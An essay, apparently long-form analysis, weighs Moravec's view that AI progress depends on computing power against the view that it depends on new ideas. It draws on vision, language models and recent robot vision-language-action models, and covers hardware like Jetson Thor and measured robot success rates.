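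Hinton's networks learn by backpropagation. The network labels a picture, and the program compares the label with the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Paul Werbos described the method in his doctoral thesis in 1974, and Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun, at Bell Labs, had used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. His network applied small filters at every point of the picture, much like Moravec's simple operators, but training determined what each filter calculated.

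These networks first won at general object recognition in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network, AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games.

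Some new ideas helped. The designers used a simple rule that turns each unit's negative sums into zero. In one test, a network with this rule trained six times as fast as one with the older rule. They also switched off random units during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. But the basic training method was 26 years old, or 38 counting from Werbos's work.

The amount of computing explains much of the wait. AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion FLOPs to process a picture and about three times as many to learn from it, and it went through the whole collection about 90 times:

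1.4 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Better methods soon reduced this. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report. Over those seven years, hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have improved about elevenfold. The two figures allow an imaginary swap of methods and machines, counting one instruction for each FLOP:

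| Computer | Training time with 2012 methods | Training time with 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS, typical of AI research until 1990 | 16,000 years | 360 years |
| 500 MIPS, a personal computer of 1998 | 32 years | 9 months |
| 100 million MIPS, Moravec's figure for a brain | 83 minutes | 2 minutes |

In the decades of 1-MIPS computers, even the methods of 2019 would have been useless for this task. By 1998 they would have been barely adequate, for a researcher who had the photographs and could wait a long time for results. With a human-equivalent computer in 1976, someone who had read Werbos's thesis could have tried several networks a day, and Moravec expected ordinary experiments of this kind to produce the missing programs. Of the three fields, vision therefore best supports his view.

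In 1976, McCarthy asked why nobody had run a brute-force vision program on one photograph over a weekend. EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that matches a person's score at naming objects, takes about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. A PDP-10 would need about 17 minutes for this at one instruction per FLOP, or perhaps a few hours including the time to fetch the program's parameters from disk. McCarthy was therefore right that a computer of his day could run such a program, at least for naming what is in a photograph. But finding the program by the methods that produced it would have taken that computer centuries.

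### Language

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. It was the standard method for language in the mid-2010s. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, in which each token can draw directly on the earlier ones, weighting the most relevant ones more heavily. Other researchers had added this mechanism, called attention, to older networks in 2014, and the Google group found that they could drop the rest of the older design. In training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once instead of one by one, so it makes much better use of graphics processors.

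Training runs then grew larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. GPT-3, released a year later, had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold every year. A computer that matched Moravec's figure for human equivalence would have needed about a century to train GPT-3. Giving one to the researchers of 1976 would therefore not have been enough for language, even if they had also had the transformer.

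In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how much better methods and more computing had each contributed to progress in language models. They fitted a formula to published results for hundreds of models, predicting performance from a model's size, its training data and its year. By their estimate, better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Computing increased about ten-million-fold in the data they studied. Counted in factors of ten, methods contributed a little over four and computing seven.

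An estimate based on published results can count gains from size as gains from new methods, because the largest models also tend to use the newest methods. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the methods directly by reverting one component of a small transformer at a time to an older version and measuring how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the computation by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the components together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

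Most of the missing factor turned up when they trained networks of different sizes. For both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of the training compute C:

LSTM error = a × C^(−α)

transformer error = b × C^(−β)

If β is larger than α, the transformer improves faster. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which an LSTM needs more computation than a transformer with the same error, where C is the LSTM's computation:

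f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

This factor grows with C, so the same idea is worth more on a larger computer. In the experiments it rose from about 8 to 29 as the target error fell. At the budgets of 2017 it came to about 77, and for the budgets of 2023 Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these gains:

| Change | Reduction in training compute at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
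| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

The idea in the second row came from large experiments. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised spending most of any extra computing on bigger networks. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on networks that were too small. On small computers the mistake made almost no difference, so nobody would have noticed it.

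These figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many, so the numbers for 2023 assume that the curves continue far beyond the measurements. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might have done better with the same effort. The total from Gundlach and colleagues is still lower than the older estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, an error in the curves or many small improvements they did not count.

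### Dividing the credit

If the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, no single division of the credit between methods and computers is correct. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the methods of 2023 were worth only about a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP, but 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a budget 1.3 million times larger. If the new methods had arrived first, on small computers, they would have contributed the factor of 20, and the larger computers would have supplied the rest of the gain. If the larger computers had come first, the methods would have contributed the full 3,360. Counted in factors of ten, the methods account for 13% of the total gain in the first case and 37% in the second, although the machines and programs are the same.

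The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, as DeepSeek's does, gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM because people train it with more computing power every year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Much of an annual rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from increased computing power.

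This blurs the line between the quantity view and the new-ideas view. McCarthy assumed that a good enough idea would prove useful even on a slow computer, and some do, such as alpha-beta pruning. But a 1-MIPS machine would take about 300 years to perform 10^16 FLOP, and even with that much computation the newer methods would have looked like just a useful set of tricks. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea could even do worse than its rivals on a small computer and better on a large one, so researchers with small computers would be right, on their evidence, to drop it. This is a stronger form of Moravec's argument about the cart, in which the slow computer only delayed the experiments, because researchers could now draw the wrong conclusion from them.

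But the same results also count against the quantity view. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the improvement in methods, again counted in factors of ten, while small refinements account for very little. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps and that future progress may depend on finding another new design. This differs from Moravec's picture of steady trial and error, but the transformer doesn't look much like the work of an Einstein either, since it simplified networks that already used attention.

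### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

The best-known modern statement of the quantity view is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had all built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. He therefore thought researchers should build programs that can discover things, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

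According to Huxiu, Gwern once thought that Moravec's way of reasoning resembled numerology. GPT-3 persuaded him that scale mattered. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could do many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argued that a network trained to predict varied text has to keep learning about the world to reduce its errors further, so a larger network with more data acquires abilities nobody designed.

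Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, calls the view the "Compute Theory of Everything" and credits Moravec with it. He thinks one of the most consequential sentences ever written about AI is Moravec's 1998 remark that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. He expects no plateau, since much larger computers are due within a few years. He also reports that colleagues who were publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 now use AI systems in their daily work. Their change of mind is good evidence that the systems are useful, but it doesn't show what made them useful. Moravec's remark describes a correlation, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues explains how that correlation could hold while depending on a new design every decade or so.

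Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful programs still contain a great deal of human ingenuity, but that it has moved to places Sutton didn't count. His main example was vision. The designers of a network like LeCun's apply the same filters across the whole picture, so the network doesn't have to learn that a cat on the left is the same animal as a cat on the right. People also design the layers, choose the training procedure and label the pictures. Brooks wanted to count everything these programs require, including electricity, and he doubted that chips would keep improving at the old rate.

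Brooks is right that the filters took human ingenuity, and so did the transformer. But a filter that works the same everywhere is a short, general assumption that contains no information about cats. Moravec had allowed for a handful of good ideas of about that size. Brooks's argument refutes the claim that computing power needs no ideas, but Moravec had given up that claim by 1998. It less clearly refutes the claim that ideas come easily once the power is there.

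Yann LeCun, whose networks were early evidence for the learning approach, doubts that more computing will be enough. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and that a machine needs to learn a model of how the world works, mostly by watching it, and plan with that model. Like McCarthy, he thinks new ideas are needed, but he wants a better way for machines to learn rather than the written theory McCarthy sought.

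Gundlach and colleagues also worry that if new methods help only as computers grow, a shortage of energy or chips would slow progress in methods too, and might keep researchers from discovering them. But not all progress depends on larger training runs. They cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though each answer then takes much more computing.

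### The ingredient nobody priced

Moravec used MIPS and megabytes to measure what AI still lacked, while McCarthy joked about how many Einsteins it would need. Neither estimated how many examples AI systems would need to learn from, though Moravec knew that speech recognisers needed hundreds of hours of recordings.

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. If three people had each spent ten seconds checking every picture, the labelling would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. A laboratory could have paid for that work in 1976, but it could not have got the pictures, because hardly any existed in digital form. A PDP-10's memory would also have held only six of them at 256 by 256 points in three colours. The ImageNet project collected its photographs from the internet, where people had posted them for other reasons, and paid thousands of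 online workers to label them. Faster computers helped create this supply by making digital cameras and the web possible, but nobody could have predicted it from Moravec's chart of computer prices.

People still disagree about how much data quality matters. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, but they cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while a carefully filtered new one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took a much stronger position in their September 2026 essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If they are right, some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to algorithms came from choosing and cleaning the text. Data can also change the slope of the error curves, so its value, like the transformer's, may depend on how much computing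 power a laboratory has.

Data matters most for McCarthy's side of the argument, because he thought a program would need a theory of common sense. Language models can now discuss flat batteries and lost passports, and what to do about them, though nobody gave them such a theory. They learned what common sense they have from trillions of words by people who already had it. This counts heavily against the claim that somebody must understand common-sense reasoning before a machine can do any of it. It doesn't match Moravec's plan either, because he wanted robots to acquire common sense from the bottom up, through seeing and moving, and these programs took a large part of it from writing.

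### Moravec's verdict

Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed Moravec for a profile published in *New York* magazine in July 2026. In Huxiu's account of what appears to be the same interview, Moravec declines much of the credit for foresight, saying that sometimes one is just lucky. He also says that his disagreement with McCarthy was his main reason for writing his books.

Moravec had not expected Hinton's networks to succeed. Infobae and Huxiu both report his amazement that ideas he had considered silly could, practically overnight, pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. According to Huxiu, he had dismissed neural networks because they seemed to him to copy a structure their makers didn't understand, much as cargo cults built control towers and aeroplanes out of bamboo and hoped for the real thing. McCarthy had made a similar complaint in 1976 about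 arguing from the advantages of neurons. Moravec could accept crude methods when he understood what each part did, but not methods that worked for reasons nobody knew.

According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans thinks Moravec's forecasting method fails on inspection, because the estimate of the brain's computing power was doubtful and computing power has grown unevenly since 1988. He still considers the emphasis on computing brilliant and says the prediction turned out to be accurate. Whether it was accurate depends on how broadly one reads the prediction, since *Mind Children* was about machines that could do everything people do, including physical work.

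Moravec is also a little hard on himself when he admits that he expected coded modules, since he already knew in 1998 that large robot programs learned most of their content. His mistake was to expect that people would still design a separate module for each ability and let learning fill in the details. In a language model, people design one general network and a training procedure, and the network develops internal organisation for grammar, arithmetic and everything else during training. Surprisingly, Moravec underestimated how much design work computing power could replace, even though he had written *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*.

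## Robots that carry human-scale processors

A builder can now buy a computer with roughly the speed that Moravec thought would match a human brain and put it inside a robot. This is the most direct test of his view, because anything the robot still can't do must, at least for now, have some explanation other than too little computing power.

### The price forecasts

Moravec forecast several times when computers would reach human equivalence, and both the target and the budget changed. In the 1970s he expected a million dollars to buy 10^12 instructions per second within ten years. In 2004 he recalled the budget as a few billion dollars, for an Apollo-scale project to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. When no such project appeared, he thought an effort like the weapons laboratories' could provide the power in about 20 years. That forecast was good, since a computer at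 Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, passed a trillion operations per second in late 1996, although nobody used it to develop a mind.

His later forecasts were about cheap computers, and graphics cards met them early:

| Forecast | Speed | Due | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2017, on a $699 card, in 32-bit arithmetic |
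| Journal article, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computers before 2030 | 2020, on a $699 card, in 16-bit arithmetic; 2025, on a $1,999 card, in 32-bit arithmetic |

These are list prices for the card alone, and the rest of the computer adds several hundred dollars. In his 1998 article, Moravec wrote that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. On processing speed, he was right or slightly too cautious, if a FLOP counts as an instruction.

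### How fast is a robot's computer?

NVIDIA began selling Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots, in August 2025. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, gives its top speed as 2,070 trillion FLOP/s, about 20 times Moravec's figure for a brain. It draws 40 to 130 watts. The developer kit cost $3,499 at launch, and TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available* gives $2,999 for the module that goes into a finished robot. The kit's price has since risen to $5,499, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page.

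The 2,070 trillion figure is for four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It also assumes a sparse network, in which half of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, and it counts the multiplications by those zeros even though the chip skips them. When NVIDIA first announced Thor in 2024, it promised 800 trillion FLOP/s. Hackster's *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders* points out that the higher figure requires going from eight-bit numbers to sparse four-bit ones.

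The published specifications allow several other counts. The graphics processor has 2,560 cores running at up to 1.57 billion cycles a second. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, as such cores normally do on 32-bit numbers, the total is:

2,560 × 1.57 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Thor also has 14 processor cores for general programs, each running at 2.6 billion cycles a second. The first row below assumes that each core completes three instructions per cycle.

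| What is counted | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on the ordinary cores | 1.1 × 10^11 | 1/900 |
| FLOPs on 32-bit numbers | 8 × 10^12 | 1/12 |
| FLOPs on 16-bit numbers | 2.6 × 10^14 | 2.6 times |
| FLOPs on 8-bit numbers | 5.2 × 10^14 | 5 times |
| FLOPs on 4-bit numbers | 1.0 × 10^15 | 10 times |
| FLOPs on 4-bit numbers, sparse | 2.1 × 10^15 | 21 times |

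The eight-bit row is probably the fairest for sensing. Eight bits are enough for the brightness of a point in a picture, and Carlsmith guessed that they were enough for a synapse. But Moravec's hundred instructions for detecting an edge included fetching numbers and tracking position in the picture, and none of the FLOP rows count such work. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* uses a formula, fitted to real computers, that converts 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That would make Thor's lead larger, although the formula comes from older machines with a different mix of work.

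Thor reaches the speed Moravec wanted if the robot's program is a neural network that can work with low-precision numbers. A program of the kind Moravec wrote, full of branches and special cases, would run mostly on Thor's ordinary processor cores, at about a thousandth of that speed.

### Fast enough, with too little memory

Moravec's definition of human equivalence also requires 10^14 bytes of memory, one for each synapse. Thor has 128 gigabytes, about 1/800 of that. By his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, that much memory suits a computer of 128,000 MIPS, which he would have compared to a mouse.

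The memory shortfall may matter less than it seems, because current robot programs don't fill the memory they have. A model with five billion parameters takes ten gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so Thor could hold a dozen such models. Thor also has connections for adding disks. Moravec's figure was based on a guess about how brains store what they learn, and a program might store the same knowledge more compactly.

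Memory bandwidth is a more serious concern. Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory in about half a second, close to the one second Moravec favored for a computer. But at its eight-bit speed, the processor can do about 1,900 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Unless the program uses each number many times after fetching it, most of the processor sits idle. A brain doesn't have this problem, because a synapse stores its strength where the signal passes.

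Maheshwari's tests show the effect. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 12.6 tokens a second on Thor. At two FLOPs per parameter for each token, that takes 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a fiftieth of Moravec's figure, although processing the users' prompts takes more. If Thor had the full 10^14 bytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth, reading all of it once would take six minutes.

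The memory condition therefore still matters for a robot that needs quick access to wide knowledge. A clumsy robot with a Thor inside isn't a counterexample to Moravec's claim about human equivalence, because it lacks the memory his definition requires. It does have the speed and memory he assigned to simpler animals, so it is fair to ask whether it can do what he expected at those levels.

### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

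Moravec planned for robots to retrace the evolution of intelligence in four generations. The first would follow programs rigidly. If it banged its elbow on a cupboard while making beef Stroganoff, its owner would have to move it or ask the software company for a fix. The second would learn from rewards and penalties, so after enough collisions it would chop with the other arm. The third would have a simulator of its surroundings and practise the recipe there before cooking. The fourth would add a reasoning program that took its facts from the simulator.

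Moravec postponed these dates over time. The first column of dates comes from *The Universal Robot*, in which he gave each generation a decade. The second comes from 2003, when he also raised his estimate of the power each generation would need. The power figures come from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, written between the two.

| Generation | Power (MIPS) | Due, as of 1991 | Due, as of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
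| Lizard: any simple chore, by program | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | 2020 |
| Mouse: learns from reward | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | about 2033 |
| Monkey: rehearses in simulation | 5 million | 2020–2030 | about 2043 |
| Human: reasons about what it knows | 100 million | 2030–2040 | about 2053 |

By 2010, it was easy to buy the 5,000 MIPS of computing power that Moravec associated with a lizard. The PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels that went on sale that year for $400,000, carried two server computers with far more than that between them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed one to fold towels it had never seen before. It succeeded with all 50, taking about 25 minutes per towel. Moravec had expected his first generation of robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals by then. The PR2 is one of the clearest cases of a robot that had the computing power he thought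 necessary but lacked the abilities he expected.

By 2020, shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners that learned their way around a home, recharged themselves and emptied their dust into a larger container, as Moravec had predicted. He had also expected robots with arms to follow, but few homes had one. The older timetable had robots reaching the mouse level in 2020. In 2019, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning and thousands of years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand finished one in five attempts with the hardest scrambles.

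That hand rehearsed in simulation, an ability Moravec had reserved for the monkey level. Abilities he assigned to different generations have since arrived out of order. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that makes programs for robots, says the method it released in March 2026 lets robots improve precise movements through practice and reward. Robots can also follow spoken requests and break a job into steps, which belongs to his fourth generation. But no company sells a robot that does simple chores as reliably as he expected the first generation to.

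The evidence against Moravec's 2003 timetable is weaker, because only its first date, 2020 for lizard-level robots, has passed. If the robot industry delivered that level by 2030, it would be ten years late. But if computing power was the main thing missing, the thousandfold increase in available power since 2010 should have made that level easy to reach.

### From camera pictures to movements

The leading robot programs are now vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network that has already learned from the internet to describe pictures and answer questions, then train it to produce movements. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence built its April 2026 model, π0.7, from Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters, and added a second network of 860 million parameters to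 generate the motions.

Such a model works in a loop. It divides the latest camera pictures into patches, turns each patch into a token, and processes these tokens along with the instruction. The second network then produces a short burst of movement for the robot's joints. In π0, the first model of the series, a burst has 50 steps, and the network starts from random numbers and corrects them ten times to produce it. The robot carries out part of the burst, takes new pictures and starts again. The Stanford cart also took pictures, planned and moved a little in each round, but a round took 15 minutes.

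The training data comes mostly from people who steer robot arms by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The network learns to predict what the operator did next, and programmers write no code specific to objects such as towels or cupboards.

These models use less computing than a robot can carry. If the pictures and the instruction come to 1,000 tokens, and the robot looks twice a second, the larger network in a model like π0.7 needs

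4 × 10^9 × 2 × 1,000 × 2 = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The smaller network adds perhaps a tenth. The total is about a sixth of Moravec's figure and a thirtieth of Thor's eight-bit speed. Robot builders cannot yet make full use of the computing power they have.

### How often they succeed

The strongest claims come from the companies that built the models. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its earlier model, π0.5, could work in entirely new environments, though it called the model "far from perfect". The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the newer model can use kitchen appliances that were not in its training data. The model also folded laundry with a type of robot arm for which it had no folding examples. ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills* repeats the company's statement that the results were comparable to those of people with hundreds of hours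 of practice at steering robots. This would be an impressive transfer of skill, but the company chose the task and judged the results itself.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movement. In the company's own tests, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) completed 57.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen jobs. That was 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best method. The largest gain came on combinations of tasks that the model had not seen in training.

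Tests on real robots often give higher numbers because the tasks are narrower. *RxBrain* (2026) reports 100 trials of each of three tasks, run after training on data from the same kinds of robots. The robots set a table in 97% of trials, folded and stored glasses in 95%, and picked up rubbish in 68%. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct with only ten trials per task, so one more success or failure changes a task's score by ten points. VLAct scored 92.5% on short, familiar jobs. On long jobs outside its training conditions it scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without VLAct's extra training.

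Models score much lower when outside researchers test them. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tasks. The model took meat off a grill every time, but it never put a peg in its place or a shape in a shape sorter. It averaged 24% across the tasks it had not trained on. Simulated images differ from the real ones that π0.5 learned from, which may partly explain the lower scores.

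*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap, standard set of real-robot tests that any laboratory can copy, with the scene inside a light box to keep conditions the same. Its developers ran more than 800 trials of 90 seconds on seven models. One of them, ACT, succeeded in nine of 50 attempts at familiar tasks and three of 40 at unfamiliar ones. ACT is an older, smaller design without the broad training of the newer models, so its scores are a baseline rather than the state of the art.

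Moravec had a tougher standard than any of these tests. From experience with industrial customers, he concluded that a robot had to work for six months between mistakes. Customers sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner. A household robot that does 20 chores a day with a 97% success rate would fail about every second day. To last six months, it could fail only once in 3,600 chores, a success rate of 99.97%, and a test of 100 trials is far too short to detect such a rate.

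### What robots still lack

Four explanations compete for the gap between the processor and the performance, and they call for different remedies.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, blames a shortage of training data. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable dataset exists for robots, because internet videos don't record the forces and joint movements involved. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to about 11 years of recording, and Goldberg's figure for text is about 9,000 times larger. An hour of robot data contains more raw information than an hour of reading, but much of the robot data is repetitive because it shows the same few kitchens.

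Published scaling results support him. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that a robot's performance in new places improved as a power law with the number of different places and objects it trained on. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, they reached about 90% success in unfamiliar surroundings using data four people could collect in an afternoon. This is encouraging for any single chore, but there are hundreds of chores in a home.

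Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, and let them collect data while they work. He co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots on this plan, so he has a stake in whether it works. The plan is also close to Moravec's proposal, with customers paying for the search.

Rodney Brooks thinks the data is the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands from pictures, because people rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person picked up and lit a match in a few seconds. When the person's fingertips were numbed, it took about four times as long, with repeated fumbling. Brooks added that speech and image recognition succeeded only after engineers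 spent decades learning to record sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

The match is good evidence for Brooks's view of fine work. The failures of π0.5 with pegs and shape sorters are consistent with that view, although they could equally come from misjudging position. For ordinary chores, the remote operators are evidence against Brooks, because they usually see through cameras and feel little or nothing, yet they fold shirts and clear tables with the same grippers. Every successful demonstration in the training data shows that the robot's body was adequate for that task under human control. Moravec made the same point in 2000, writing that mechanical bodies adequate for manual work already existed and only the minds were missing.

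Onboard power and response time also limit robots, but they explain less. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run Thor alone at full power for almost eight hours. Maheshwari reports that NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.5 produced 41.5 outputs a second on Thor, up from 15.2 on the previous product. The rate on Thor is fast enough for most chores, though a much larger model would be too slow to catch a falling glass. But a robot arm bolted to a bench needs no battery and can use a rack of processors in the next room. Physical Intelligence offers robot models that run in a data centre for its customers' machines. If onboard computing were the main obstacle, robots connected to outside processors should be far ahead of those that are not, but no such lead is apparent in the published results.

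A robot may also need a certain amount of computing power before more experience helps it. Generalist, a robotics start-up, reported in November 2025 that its smaller models stopped absorbing new data during training, while those with seven billion parameters or more kept improving. This is the company's own result, but it is the best recent support for Moravec's side.

The last explanation is that the field lacks an idea. A 17-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 100,000 hours, as long as Xiaomi's recordings, and can work in a strange kitchen without much trouble. The teenager spent only some of that time handling things and had a head start from evolution, but the comparison still suggests that a much better way of learning exists. *RxBrain* provides a little evidence that methods matter. Its model was trained to plan intermediate goals and skipped the usual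 extra stage of training on robot actions, yet it got a higher average than π0 and π0.5 when all three learned from the same robot data. *Beyond Data Scaling* is less helpful because its baseline had no robot pre-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better method from that of additional data.

Self-driving cars help to choose between these explanations. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes them as already much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing on public roads. They have to see, predict and move among people in real time, so their success counts against the idea that machines lack some general principle of perception and movement. But drivers produce data whenever they drive, a car should avoid touching anything, and it has plenty of room and power for computers. The success of cars and the difficulties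 of household robots therefore fit the data and touch explanations well.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec gave his own reason why household chores would come late. He wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but that engineers struggled or failed to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His 1991 example was chess. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while a robot that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

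He explained it by evolution. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain is very well organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms, so a computer doesn't have to be very good at it to match them.

In the 1998 article he pictured this as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power was a slowly rising flood. It had displaced human calculators decades before and had just reached the chess players. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half-century, by about 2048.

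*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers ignore these because they are trivial or hopeless. They study only the tasks on which people and machines differ, and this selection makes difficulty for people appear negatively related to difficulty for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states a weaker version that survives this objection, which is that the difficulty of a task for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI.

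The essay also disputes that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Early programs reasoned well only in closed worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about anything else takes common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox itself. The essay also warns against treating the paradox as reassurance that progress in robotics will be slow. Researchers once cited object recognition as a skill that machines would find hard for a long time, but it improved suddenly after 2012. Moravec's explanation concerns how much practice evolution had given the brain, so it can't be used to predict when engineers will find a method that works.

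### Language before hands

Computers have not gained human abilities in the order Moravec's map suggested. Conversation belongs with social interaction among the abilities they would reach last, yet language models could hold a conversation well before any robot could reliably clear a table. In 1991 Moravec thought the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from building machines that see and move. He expected a reasoning program to be added last, once the robot's simulator could supply it with facts about knives and cups. Vision-language-action models reverse this order. π0.7, for example, started as a network trained on words and pictures, and the part that moves the arms was added last.

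This is strong evidence against Moravec's route as a forecast, and against his belief that a machine had to understand the physical world by acting in it before it could talk sensibly about it. But it doesn't show that the route was impossible. Another route succeeded first partly because people had already written down much of what they know but hadn't recorded what their hands do. Moravec's ranking of the difficulties was more accurate than his forecast of the route, since handling objects has turned out to be harder for machines than writing about them.

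The effect on Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second is less clear. Language models can run on less than a hundredth of that, but Moravec could reply that language, like arithmetic, is something the brain does inefficiently, and that his figure is for the sensing and moving it does well. Current robot models run on roughly a sixth of his figure and are much clumsier than people. Moravec would have expected this from too small a computer, but it could also be that 10^13 operations per second is enough and the models have had too little practice. If a robot with a model of today's size learns to handle objects as well as a person does, his estimate for the brain was too high.
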